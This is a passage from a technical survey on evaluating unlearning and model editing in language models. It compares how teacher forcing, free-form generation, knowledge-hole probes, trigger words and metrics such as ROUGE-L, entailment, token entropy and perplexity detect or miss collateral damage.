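Model editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, usually by giving it a new answer to one question. Researchers had reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7B's wrong answers, then asked the questions again under realistic conditions. The average success rate was 38.5%.

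They traced the difference to the tests by changing one condition at a time. The table shows the success rates of five methods on Llama-3-8B with an ordinary instruction in the prompt. In the first column, the test uses teacher forcing, cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, and counts matching tokens. In the second, the model writes its own answer. In the third, a judge model marks that answer, and in the fourth, the model also decides where to stop.

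| Editing method | Teacher forcing (%) | Model writes (%) | Judge marks (%) | Model decides when to stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues single out teacher forcing in their summary, but the last step lowered scores more for four of the five methods. Many edited models wrote the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. A test that cuts the text after the first "Röntgen" marks this as correct. Lettered MMLU scoring also misses this kind of failure.

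The closest parallel to a retain test is an experiment in which models were edited 1,000 times in a row and then asked unrelated questions. Llama-3-8B edited with WISE scored 74.3% under the old procedure, which uses teacher forcing, and 10.4% under the realistic one. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, scored 100% under both. GRACE's score shows that the realistic procedure doesn't lower the score of a model whose unrelated behaviour is intact, so the low WISE score points to real damage that teacher forcing had hidden.

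### Measuring what unlearning added

The severity of the damage in compressed or edited models is a poor guide to how much damage unlearning will do. Compression changes the parameters without targeting particular text, and editing raises the probability of a new answer, whereas gradient ascent and similar unlearning methods only lower the probability of the text they target. Unlearning methods that teach a refusal are closer to editing. It is safer to assume that the tests will miss the same kinds of damage in unlearned models, because these gaps come from the tests' design, however the model was changed.

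To find out how much of a gap unlearning caused, a tester needs both scores for both models, preferably on the same questions. Let $R$ be the accuracy from ranking the options and $W$ the accuracy of the written answers, with subscripts for the original and unlearned models. The change in the gap is

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{unl}} - W_{\text{unl}}) - (R_{\text{orig}} - W_{\text{orig}})$$

Llama-2-7B starts with $R = 34.9$ and $W = 41.0$, a gap of −6.1. If an unlearned version scored 33% on both, the gap would be zero, but $\Delta$ would be 6.1 because the model would have lost 8 points in writing and only about 2 in ranking.

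The comparison works only if both models get the same prompts, chat template, answer stem, stopping rule and grading procedure. On TOFU and MUSE, the baseline should be the model after its preparatory training, so that $\Delta$ excludes the damage from that step.

Even a properly measured $\Delta$ can mislead when a model loses all the ability being tested, because guessing keeps accuracy above zero only on the ranking test. A model that falls from 60% on both tests to 25% on ranking and 0% on written answers has a $\Delta$ of 25, as if its ranking ability had partly survived. A model that stays at 60% on ranking but falls to 35% on written answers has the same $\Delta$, though it ranks the options as well as before. Publishing the accuracies on both tests, before and after, lets a reader tell these two models apart.

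## Does switching to free-form questions find all the damage?

Free-form tests find damage that option rankings miss, but only on the kinds of question they include. An unlearned model may answer questions about cooking or history normally but write nonsense when a prompt mentions a virus. A test without such prompts can miss this damage, whether it is free-form or multiple-choice.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, showed this without changing the format. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, collected Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, 352,961 in all. For a forgotten topic $c$, they define the damage at distance $x$ as

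$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' : d(c,c') = x}\left[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\right]$$

where $U$ is accuracy on questions about topic $c'$, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. The distance $d$ depends on how similar the articles' texts are. The result is a curve, whereas MMLU gives one average over subjects that are mostly far from the forgotten topic.

The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most on questions near the forgotten topics and, for nearly all the methods, recovered on more distant ones. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. According to Rinberg and colleagues, earlier reports had tested the same methods on MMLU and found only minimal losses. Peleg and colleagues object that distance alone doesn't determine which questions a model should still answer, so some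 of the loss close to the topic may be intended. That explanation is less plausible for the losses on distant topics.

### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for similar losses in written answers. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
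- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates side effects from the forgetting that the experimenter wanted.

The study covered Zephyr-7B after RMU had removed WMDP's biology material, and Mistral-7B-Instruct after three other methods had removed 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The three methods were LLMU, GAKL (gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model on retain data) and NPOGD (NPO with ordinary training on retain data).

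A language model generated the "adjacent prompts" by picking keywords from the forget texts and writing a harmless question about each. For example, a text about explosives might lead to a question about the use of potassium nitrate in farming. The unlearned model was not used to choose these prompts.

A second set of prompts came from an automated search. A prompt-writing model turns a starting question into a new prompt $q$, the unlearned model writes an answer $r$, and a judge model gives the pair a score $J(q,r)$. The score is 0 if the prompt is not a valid question and 10 if the prompt is valid and the answer is gibberish. Other answers get between 0 and 9, with worse answers scoring higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the prompt writer to maximise

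$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(q,r) + \lambda_{\text{ng}} N_{\text{ng}}(q) + \lambda_{\text{s}} N_{\text{s}}(q)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{en}} H$$

The two $N$ terms reward variety in wording and in meaning. $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the prompt writer for drifting from a reference version of itself, and the entropy $H$ encourages it to keep exploring. Without such terms, it could keep repeating one prompt that always triggers a failure.

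The team kept only the prompts that scored 10. A language model then filtered both collections, removing invalid questions and those that the forget set could help answer. For RMU, this cut the adjacent prompts from 1,000 to 105 and the searched prompts from 1,627 to 359. Removing near-duplicates then reduced the 359 searched prompts to 75. So few prompts remained probably because RMU's forget set consists of biology papers full of harmless information.

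| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Score on adjacent prompts (1–10) | Lowest mark, adjacent prompts (%) | Lowest mark, searched prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7 | 98.7 |

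RMU looks almost harmless on both standard tests, even though one of them, MT-Bench, is a free-form test scored by a judge. But on adjacent prompts, RMU's average score fell by more than three points, and 48 of its 105 answers got the lowest mark.

The unlearned model failed on 74 of the 75 searched prompts (98.7%), but this doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The search kept only prompts the model had already failed on, so the figure mainly shows that it fails again on the same questions. The 45.7% failure rate on adjacent prompts is more informative because nobody selected those prompts for failure. However, it applies only to questions that share vocabulary with the forget texts, which most users seldom ask.

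The searched prompts have two other weaknesses as evidence. The filtering checks that a question is valid and lies outside the forget set, but not that the original model answered it well. The original averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the prompts found for the three Mistral models, compared with 7.75 for RMU, so some of the Mistral prompts may not meet the team's definition of a hole. An extensive search could also find bad answers from a model that hasn't been unlearned. Running the same search on the original model would show how much of the result comes from unlearning.

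### Where the failures were

The prompts found by the search are more useful for showing which topics the damage affects. For RMU, they were nearly all about viruses, vaccines, diagnosis and epidemiology, even though the search had also started from general encyclopedia topics. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model wrote fragments that did not form a sentence.

For the other three methods, the search found failures on everyday subjects. The GAKL model answered a question about edible mushrooms by repeating "here". The NPOGD model began a sentence about catching butterflies and then kept repeating "1." All three Mistral models failed when asked about the best way to lose weight, which has little to do with drugs or weapons.

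LLMU's answers were often readable but irrelevant. On weight loss, it wrote "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". The judge scored answers to the searched prompts from 1 to 5 on separate criteria, and LLMU averaged 2.69 for fluency and 1.07 for relevance. RMU scored close to 1 on both.

Ko and colleagues also tested LLMU at several points in training:

| Training step | Harmful answers on the forget set (%) | Adjacent prompts (1–10) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
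|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 | 7.16 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4 | 7.01 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0 | 3.45 | 5.08 |

By step 600, the model gave harmful answers to only about two of the 50 forget prompts, and its score on adjacent prompts had barely dropped. Removing those last two harmful answers halved the adjacent score. This fits the mathematics of gradient ascent, which makes its largest updates on tokens that the model has already unlearned. The damage therefore depends heavily on the stopping rule, which here was zero harmful answers.

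Most of these experiments trained a small set of added parameters. When the team repeated LLMU on all the parameters with three random seeds, the MT-Bench score barely changed (6.70 to 6.62), while the adjacent score fell from 7.33 to 5.24 and the searched score from 6.25 to 2.36. Two other judge models gave similar results. However, the adjacent score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.05. The team reports that the drop is statistically significant ($p = 0.016$), but that value matches a test that treats nine sets of answers as independent. The answers came from only three trained models, so the $p$-value overstates the evidence for a consistent drop on adjacent prompts.

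### Failed repairs

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the LLMU model by training it on the prompts it had failed. Ordinary training raised the adjacent score from 3.45 to 7.49, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts. Training it to match the original model's probabilities raised the adjacent score to 7.23, but harmful answers returned on 90% of the forget prompts. In both cases, they searched again and found new failures.

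They also tried adding the holes to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model. Each round used 600 searched prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 questions from TruthfulQA. Harmful answers did not return, but after one round the average score on the 600 searched prompts had risen only from 1.11 to 2.25, although the model had just trained on them. Over three rounds, the adjacent score swung from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66, even though most of the adjacent prompts were in the retain set throughout.

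The low scores on newly searched prompts are weaker evidence of failure, because each search again kept only the worst cases. After the probability-matching repair, 15% of the new prompts got the lowest mark, compared with 89.4% before it. The repair made low-scoring prompts harder to find, but largely by undoing the unlearning.

### Probes graded by meaning, form and shared words

Peleg and colleagues planned their retain probes in advance. Their benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events, 2026), asks models to forget four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Its retain probes test different ways in which forgetting might spread. These are the kinds of probe for the Challenger disaster:

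| Kind of probe | What it shares with the forget set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A related subject, in 16 tiers from close to distant | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight |
| Sentence form | The wording of a forget question, with unrelated names | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres |
| Shared words | A word from the forget set in another sense | The depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench |
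| General knowledge | Nothing | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

The model writes its own answer, usually one to four words long, and a judge model checks it against the correct one. The five most distant tiers never appear in training, so they test whether protection carries over to new subjects.

The next table compares the original models with three models after unlearning all four topics in turn. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. Figures are percentages except for the win rate.

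| Test | Ministral-3-3B, original | Ministral-3-3B, PDU | Qwen3.5-9B, original | Qwen3.5-9B, PDU | Qwen3.5-9B, JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 67.0 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| All retain probes | 53.1 | 42.2 | 52.0 | 29.5 | 52.5 |
| Meaning, closest tier | 38.7 | 18.7 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Meaning, next ten tiers | 40.5 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 40.2 |
| Meaning, five most distant tiers | 58.8 | 42.6 | 56.4 | 30.0 | 54.6 |
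| Sentence form | 33.5 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 33.5 |
| Shared words | 63.5 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| General knowledge | 94.0 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 44.0 | 92.0 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

PDU raised Ministral's MMLU score by 1.7 points but lowered its accuracy on the retain probes by almost 11 points. The rise is probably noise, because the team used only 2,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy on the probes fell by six points on general knowledge, 20 on the closest subjects and 16 on the most distant ones. A free-form test made up only of general-knowledge questions would have missed most of the loss.

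Chat prompts can also miss damage. On Ministral, NPO and JensUn++ both had win rates of about 0.46, but NPO scored 41.4% on the retain probes and JensUn++ scored 50.1%.

In the opposite case, JensUn on Qwen scored slightly higher than the original model on the retain probes, but its win rate was only 0.27 and its repetition score also fell. As with SimNPO on LPF, the short factual answers did not reveal the problems in longer ones. Retain probes of this kind can show which knowledge survived, but they can't replace prompts that need a longer reply.

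SUITE's training data may also help explain why Ko and colleagues had so much trouble with repairs. On the Challenger topic, GradDiff scored 23.8% on the retain probes after training with a retain set of related space missions and accidents, and 45.2% after training with SUITE's wider mix, compared with 51.1% for the original model. SUITE's forget data was also more varied, so the retain set may not account for all of the improvement. Still, protecting several kinds of neighbouring question before unlearning seems to work better than repairing the failures afterwards. The evaluation questions were new but came from the same design as the training data, so a search might still find failures outside that design.

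### Does gibberish on forget questions count as damage?

In the same experiments, GradDiff left Llama-3.2-3B writing gibberish in 84.1% of its answers to questions about the topics it was supposed to forget. The model did much better on other topics. Its accuracy on the retain probes was 47.4%, compared with 53.2% for the original model, and its win rate was 0.47.

The rate of gibberish on forget questions is a poor guide to damage elsewhere. The Qwen model unlearned with JensUn produced gibberish in 91.9% of those answers but lost nothing on the retain probes. The Ministral model unlearned with NPO produced it in only 12.8%, yet lost nearly 12 points on the retain probes. If a paper reports one gibberish rate without specifying which questions it covers, either model could look more damaged.

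Whether gibberish on forget questions counts as damage depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the aim is to keep weapons knowledge from an attacker, junk tokens work as well as a refusal. Peleg and colleagues reject gibberish and want a clear refusal, because a method that only suppresses the right answer doesn't control what replaces it. Some of their models invented sexual scandals when asked about Britney Spears, which the researchers consider unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds.

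Refusals have drawbacks too. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, point out that a model retrained without the forget set would not give a standard "I don't know", and that such a reply may reveal what was removed. Imitating the retrained model isn't clearly better, since that model might make up an answer. They regard the right behaviour as unsettled.

In a public chatbot, gibberish is a problem even on a topic the model was meant to forget. A student who asks about the Challenger disaster gets no sign that the developer removed the subject on purpose, and may reasonably conclude that the program is broken. But this fault in how the model declines doesn't show that it has lost an ability it should have kept, so the two problems should be reported as separate figures.

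### Global and triggered damage

The failures in these studies fall into two broad kinds. Global damage appears on ordinary prompts whatever their subject, so a modest set of generic chat prompts will catch it. PDU's Qwen model, with a win rate of 0.08, is an example. Triggered damage appears only when a prompt contains something the model associates with the forget set, such as a topic, a word or a way of phrasing a question. Generic prompts seldom contain the trigger, so they usually miss this damage.

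A single capital letter can determine whether a free-form question reveals the damage. The question about repeated letters in "Challenger" was one of ten harmless questions that Peleg and colleagues asked the models trained with that word only in the forget data. The RMU model wrote gibberish for all ten. When they changed the word to "challenger", it gave plausible answers, although many were wrong. For example, it gave "Adversary" as the opposite of a challenger in a title fight. This model looked undamaged on standard tests, with an MMLU score of 57.2% against the original's 58.0% and a win rate of 0.485, while its accuracy on questions about the shuttle had fallen from 44% to zero.

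Triggers also work inside multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term from WMDP's forget texts, so an algebra question might offer a viral enzyme as an answer. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points. Hu and colleagues note that Thaker and colleagues had found a similar drop by inserting a single term that was frequent in the forget texts.

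In free-form tests, Hu and colleagues put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. One model, unlearned with gradient ascent and a penalty on retain data, could still roughly state Euler's theorem when asked about it alone, with some junk tokens mixed in. When a question about norovirus came first, it did not get to the theorem. Across their datasets, the unlearned models' answers contained much less of the original model's answer to the retain question when the two questions were joined than when the retain question was asked alone. On RWKU, for example, the overlap for gradient ascent fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Hu and colleagues don't report this drop for the original model, which might also answer more briefly when asked two questions, so unlearning may not account for the whole drop.

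Both kinds of damage also occur in models that handle images. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed unsafe content from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then used harmless patterns from the forgotten answers, such as step-by-step instructions, to write new prompts on subjects like cooking. After NPO, the model scored zero on all three standard tests and 1.00 out of 10 on the new prompts, which is global damage. After RMU, it kept its scores on two of the standard tests and lost eight points on the third, but its answer quality on the new prompts fell from 7.17 to 1.47.

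The trigger there may be broader than a topic, since many ordinary requests call for step-by-step instructions. The paper's method, SPAR, restored answer quality to 7.07 on LLaVA without letting unsafe content through. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B it also kept answer quality high, but attacks succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 17% before unlearning. A good score on benign probes therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything.

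Simple arithmetic shows why generic chat prompts miss triggered damage. Suppose that a share $s$ of the test prompts contains the trigger, and that the unlearned model loses every comparison on those prompts and ties on the rest. Its win rate is then

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

If one prompt in 100 contains the trigger, the win rate is 0.495, which is indistinguishable from parity. The trigger would have to appear in one prompt in ten to lower the win rate from 0.5 to 0.45, a drop about the size of the noise in Singh and colleagues' comparisons. If 1% of all prompts contain the trigger, a random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them.

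A model can also have both kinds of damage. LLMU lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench and 3.8 on the adjacent prompts in Ko and colleagues' main experiment. One way to separate the two kinds is to ask the same question with and without the suspected trigger, as in the capital-letter test. RMU recovered without the capital letter, whereas GradDiff wrote badly in both versions. The test also has to include the original model, because removing the trigger can change its answer too. When asked which ship the Challenger Deep was named after, the original Llama model correctly answered "HMS Challenger" if the question had the capital letter, but wrongly answered "Trieste" if it didn't.

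## How can free-form answers be scored without a judge model?

Once a tester has chosen the prompts, something has to mark the answers. A program can do this cheaply and gives the same result every time, but each automatic measure detects only some kinds of damage. Suppose a tester asks which planet has the shortest year and how long that year is. The reference answer is "Mercury has the shortest year, about 88 days." Four models reply as follows:

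| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | Mercury has the shortest year, about 88 days. |
| Paraphrased | Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days, less than any other planet. |
| Looping | Mercury has the shortest year, about 88 days, followed by "days" twelve more times |
| False | Venus has the shortest year, about 225 days. |

### Tasks with checkable answers

The simplest measure is exact match. A program compares the answer with the reference, usually ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks any other difference as an error. It would accept the correct version and reject the other three, including the paraphrase. A looser measure searches the answer for a key item. A search for "88" accepts the correct, paraphrased and looping versions and rejects the false one.

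GSM8K uses a similar check. The model writes out its working for a school mathematics problem, and a program compares the final number with the correct answer. A damaged model is unlikely to reach the right number by luck, because it has to work through several steps and has no listed options to guess from. But the program ignores the working, and it may also miss it if the model starts repeating itself after the answer.

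IFEval needs no reference answers because its prompts contain instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Nonsense can satisfy some of these instructions. If the prompt asked for at least 15 words, only the looping version of the four would pass. This may partly explain why the Qwen model that Fan and colleagues unlearned with NPO did better on IFEval than on GSM8K.

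Two checkable tasks can give very different results for the same model. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people and then ran several general tests, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Their own method, ME, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary on forget texts. All the methods in the table also included ordinary training on retain data.

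| Method | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 75.5 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 58.8 | 27.1 | 7.4 |
| NPO | 53.5 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 72.5 | 8.6 |
| ME | 62.5 | 69.5 | 48.5 |

NPO lowered the model's GSM8K score by six points and its TriviaQA score to zero. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the TriviaQA score fell because the benchmark's short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. The zero alone doesn't show whether the model refused, wrote gibberish or gave wrong names.

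GSM8K can also miss the damage. After Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove private information from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model scored 18.6% on GSM8K, compared with 19.0% for the original. Yet three volunteers rated the fluency of the same model's answers at 1.02 out of 5. They also rated how well the answers withheld private facts, so they were presumably reading replies to forget questions, which are unlike mathematics problems. A task with checkable answers measures how well a model writes in response to that kind of prompt, and is little evidence of how well it responds to other kinds.

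### Comparing words with ROUGE-L

Most free-form questions have no single number to look for, so many unlearning papers measure how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, gives the formulas. For an answer of $n$ words and a reference of $m$ words,

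$$P = \frac{|\text{LCS}|}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{|\text{LCS}|}{m}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $F$ combines them with equal weight. The paraphrase shares four words with the reference in the right order ("Mercury", "the", "88" and "days"), so its recall is 4/8.

| Version | Words shared in order | Recall | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
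| Paraphrased | 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Looping | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| False | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The false answer scores higher than the true paraphrase on both metrics because it copies all of the reference sentence except the two words that matter. Singh and colleagues note that ROUGE-L also penalises valid answers that are more general than the reference, and they replaced it with a judge model.

The looping answer gets perfect recall because recall ignores extra text, and unlearning papers usually report recall. Yuan and colleagues describe a GradDiff model that was asked where to find the Eiffel Tower. It correctly named Paris and then wrote "work" over and over, yet its ROUGE-L score was 1. Precision would have dropped, but it also drops when a healthy model adds a helpful explanation to a short answer.

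It is also hard to tell from a moderate ROUGE-L score how much a model knows. Yuan and colleagues tested a model trained on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten. The model could not have known the answers to questions about those authors, but its score on these questions still averaged 0.41 because its invented answers were worded much like the real ones.

### Comparing meaning

Yuan and colleagues proposed two measures that depend less on exact wording. The first is the cosine similarity between the unlearned model's answer and the original model's answer to the same question, so it doesn't need a reference answer. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

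Cosine similarity is most useful for detecting drift from the original model's answer. When asked how many novels an invented author had published, one NPO model gave the wrong number and then added a list of made-up titles. Its ROUGE-L score could be high because much of its wording matched the reference, but the added titles moved its meaning away from the original answer. The wrong number alone would probably have changed the embedding very little, and cosine similarity would have the same trouble detecting "Venus" in place of "Mercury". An unlearned model also scores well if it repeats a mistake the original model made.

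Their other measure, the entailment score, addresses truth more directly. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the share of answers labeled as entailment. The model should give that label to the paraphrase about Mercury but not to the claim about Venus. It might well give it to the looping version too, since the repeated word doesn't contradict anything.

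The result of an entailment test can depend on which text comes first. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "born in London" and "born in the UK" as an example of consistent statements that simpler measures may fail to match. The first implies the second, but not the other way round. Xu and colleagues put the model's answer first when they test forgetting and the reference first when they test retention. Their retention test can therefore accept a vague but true answer, such as "born in the UK" when the reference is "born in London", whereas their forgetting test checks whether the answer still reveals the full fact.

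An NLI model can make mistakes, so Fan and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the one they used. They scored the written answers to WMDP questions with a base-sized NLI model, a larger one, and GPT-4o-mini as a marker. These are some of the results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Base NLI model | Larger NLI model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
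| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three markers ranked the twelve unlearning methods in the same order, apart from ties near zero. GPT-4o-mini marked most of the models more strictly, including the original, so scores from different markers shouldn't be compared. Averages can also match even when the markers disagree about individual answers. Resampling the questions 1,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.73 for the original model. This interval accounts for the choice of questions, but not for differences between repeated runs of the same unlearning method.

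The agreement makes the entailment score a reasonable way to rank methods by how much their models still output of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The score is a much weaker measure of writing quality, because nonsense also counts as successful forgetting.

Xu and colleagues combine entailment with a check on names and other key terms. A language model lists the key entities in the reference and in the answer, and a program computes the share of the reference's entities that the answer covers:

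$$E = \frac{|\text{entities in both}|}{|\text{entities in the reference}|}$$

An answer counts as retained if $E$ is above 0.3 and the NLI model finds no contradiction. The knowledge retention rate is the share of such answers. If the entities in the example are "Mercury" and "88 days", the correct, paraphrased and looping answers all have $E = 1$, and the false one has $E = 0$. The paraphrase now scores well, unlike under ROUGE-L, but the looping answer does too. The low threshold also makes the metric rely heavily on the NLI model. An answer that names Mercury but gives the wrong number of days has $E = 0.5$, so it counts as retained unless the NLI model detects the contradiction.

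The matching forgetting rate counts an answer as forgotten if $E$ is below 0.3 *or* there is a contradiction. Gibberish meets the first condition automatically, which is why several gradient-ascent models have a perfect forgetting rate of 1.00.

### Measuring repetition

None of these measures reliably detects a loop, so Yuan and colleagues added a third one, token entropy. If $f(w)$ is the share of an answer's tokens that are token $w$, and the answer has $|g|$ tokens in total, then

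$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_w f(w)\log_2 f(w)}{\log_2 |g|}$$

An answer's token entropy score is 1 if every token is different and 0 if all the tokens are the same. *Learn while Unlearn* (2024) used an entropy measure to assess the text of unlearned models. *R-TOFU* (2025), a benchmark for models that reason step by step, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) adopted token entropy.

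The repetition score that Singh and colleagues report is a weighted combination of the entropies $H_k$ for sequences of two and three tokens:

$$H_k = -\sum_s f_k(s)\log_2 f_k(s), \qquad \text{score} = w_2H_2 + w_3H_3$$

In the next table, each word counts as one token, and $H_2$ and $H_3$ each have a weight of 0.5. The published scores are in the hundreds because they use a different scale.

| Version | Token entropy | Repetition score (bits) |
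|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Paraphrased | 1.00 | 3.52 |
| Looping | 0.44 | 2.02 |
| False | 1.00 | 2.70 |

Both measures give the looping version the lowest score, and neither distinguishes the true answer from the false one. A string of randomly chosen words would score very well because it rarely repeats. A high score therefore rules out heavy looping but little else, as the DPO model in the RWKU experiments showed.

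The repetition score also depends on length, because a longer text can contain more different sequences. "Mercury, about 88 days" is a good answer, but it scores only 1.29, well below the loop. A low average may therefore come from loops, very short replies or many refusals, and a tester has to read the answers to find out which. Token entropy corrects for length, but not perfectly. Long, good texts reuse words such as "the", which lowers their score. A sentence of 20 different words repeated three times in a row still scores 0.73.

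Averages can hide a serious problem in a minority of answers. If 90 answers have a token entropy of 0.95 and ten are loops at 0.10, the average is 0.87, which doesn't look alarming. A count would show that one answer in ten is a loop. Ling and colleagues' degenerate-output rate is such a count. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on where the tester sets the limits, and it misses nonsense that isn't repetitive.

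### Why perplexity can favour repetition

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a scoring model that gives each token a probability $q$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here, a separate model scores text that the unlearned model generated, unlike in Doshi and Stickland's experiment. A low score is supposed to mean the text is fluent.

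Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure, reverse perplexity, along with ELM in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. They wanted a model that writes fluently even when asked about the erased topic. They gave the unlearned models WMDP questions and used Llama-3.1-8B to score answers of up to 500 tokens. A separate scoring model is important because a model stuck in a loop usually assigns high probability to its own repeated text.

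| Base model | Original | After RMU | After ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, the measure detected damage that MT-Bench missed. RMU lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1 but made the model's text on erased topics far less predictable. On Llama-3-8B, RMU lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9, yet its text appears more than twice as good as the original model's by this measure. Both results could be accurate because the tests use different prompts, but unlearning is unlikely to have improved the model's writing on the subject it removed.

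Repetition is one possible explanation, because a separate scoring model also assigns high probability to loops. Suppose the scoring model gives each of the eight words in the correct answer a probability of 0.2, for a perplexity of 5. In the looping version, another "days" soon becomes easy to predict. If the scoring model gives each of the twelve extra words a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole answer falls to about 2. A longer loop would bring the score even closer to that of perfectly predictable text.

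Real models can also produce broken text that gets a better (lower) perplexity than coherent text. In Xu and colleagues' examples, an answer consisting only of the word "at" had a perplexity of 1.22, while the original model's fluent answer to the same question scored 7.43 and ReLearn's coherent but roundabout answer scored 46.74. Gandikota and colleagues tested a version of ELM with random targets in two of its three losses. The sample they give of its output is a numbered series of the word "crefactor", but its average reverse perplexity was 9.5, better than the full method's 11.0.

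Perplexity does detect some damage, such as unconnected fragments, which are hard to predict and get a high score. But the false answer about Venus would probably score only slightly worse than the correct one, because only two of its words are surprising. Very low and very high values are both suspicious, and the original model's score on the same prompts is a better guide to what is normal than a fixed limit.

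### Combining perplexity with vocabulary

Xu and colleagues knew about this weakness and tried to correct it with two older measures of vocabulary. Their linguistic score was inspired by research on the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. For a text of $N$ words with $V$ different words, $V_1$ of which occur only once, the two measures are Brunet's index and Honoré's statistic:

$$B = N^{V^{-0.165}}, \qquad S = \frac{100\log N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

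A varied vocabulary gives a low $B$ and a high $S$. The linguistic score passes the logarithm of each measure through the logistic function $\sigma$, reversing the sign where low values are better, and takes the harmonic mean. Since $\sigma(-\log a) = 1/(1+a)$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \text{PPL} + B + 1/S}$$

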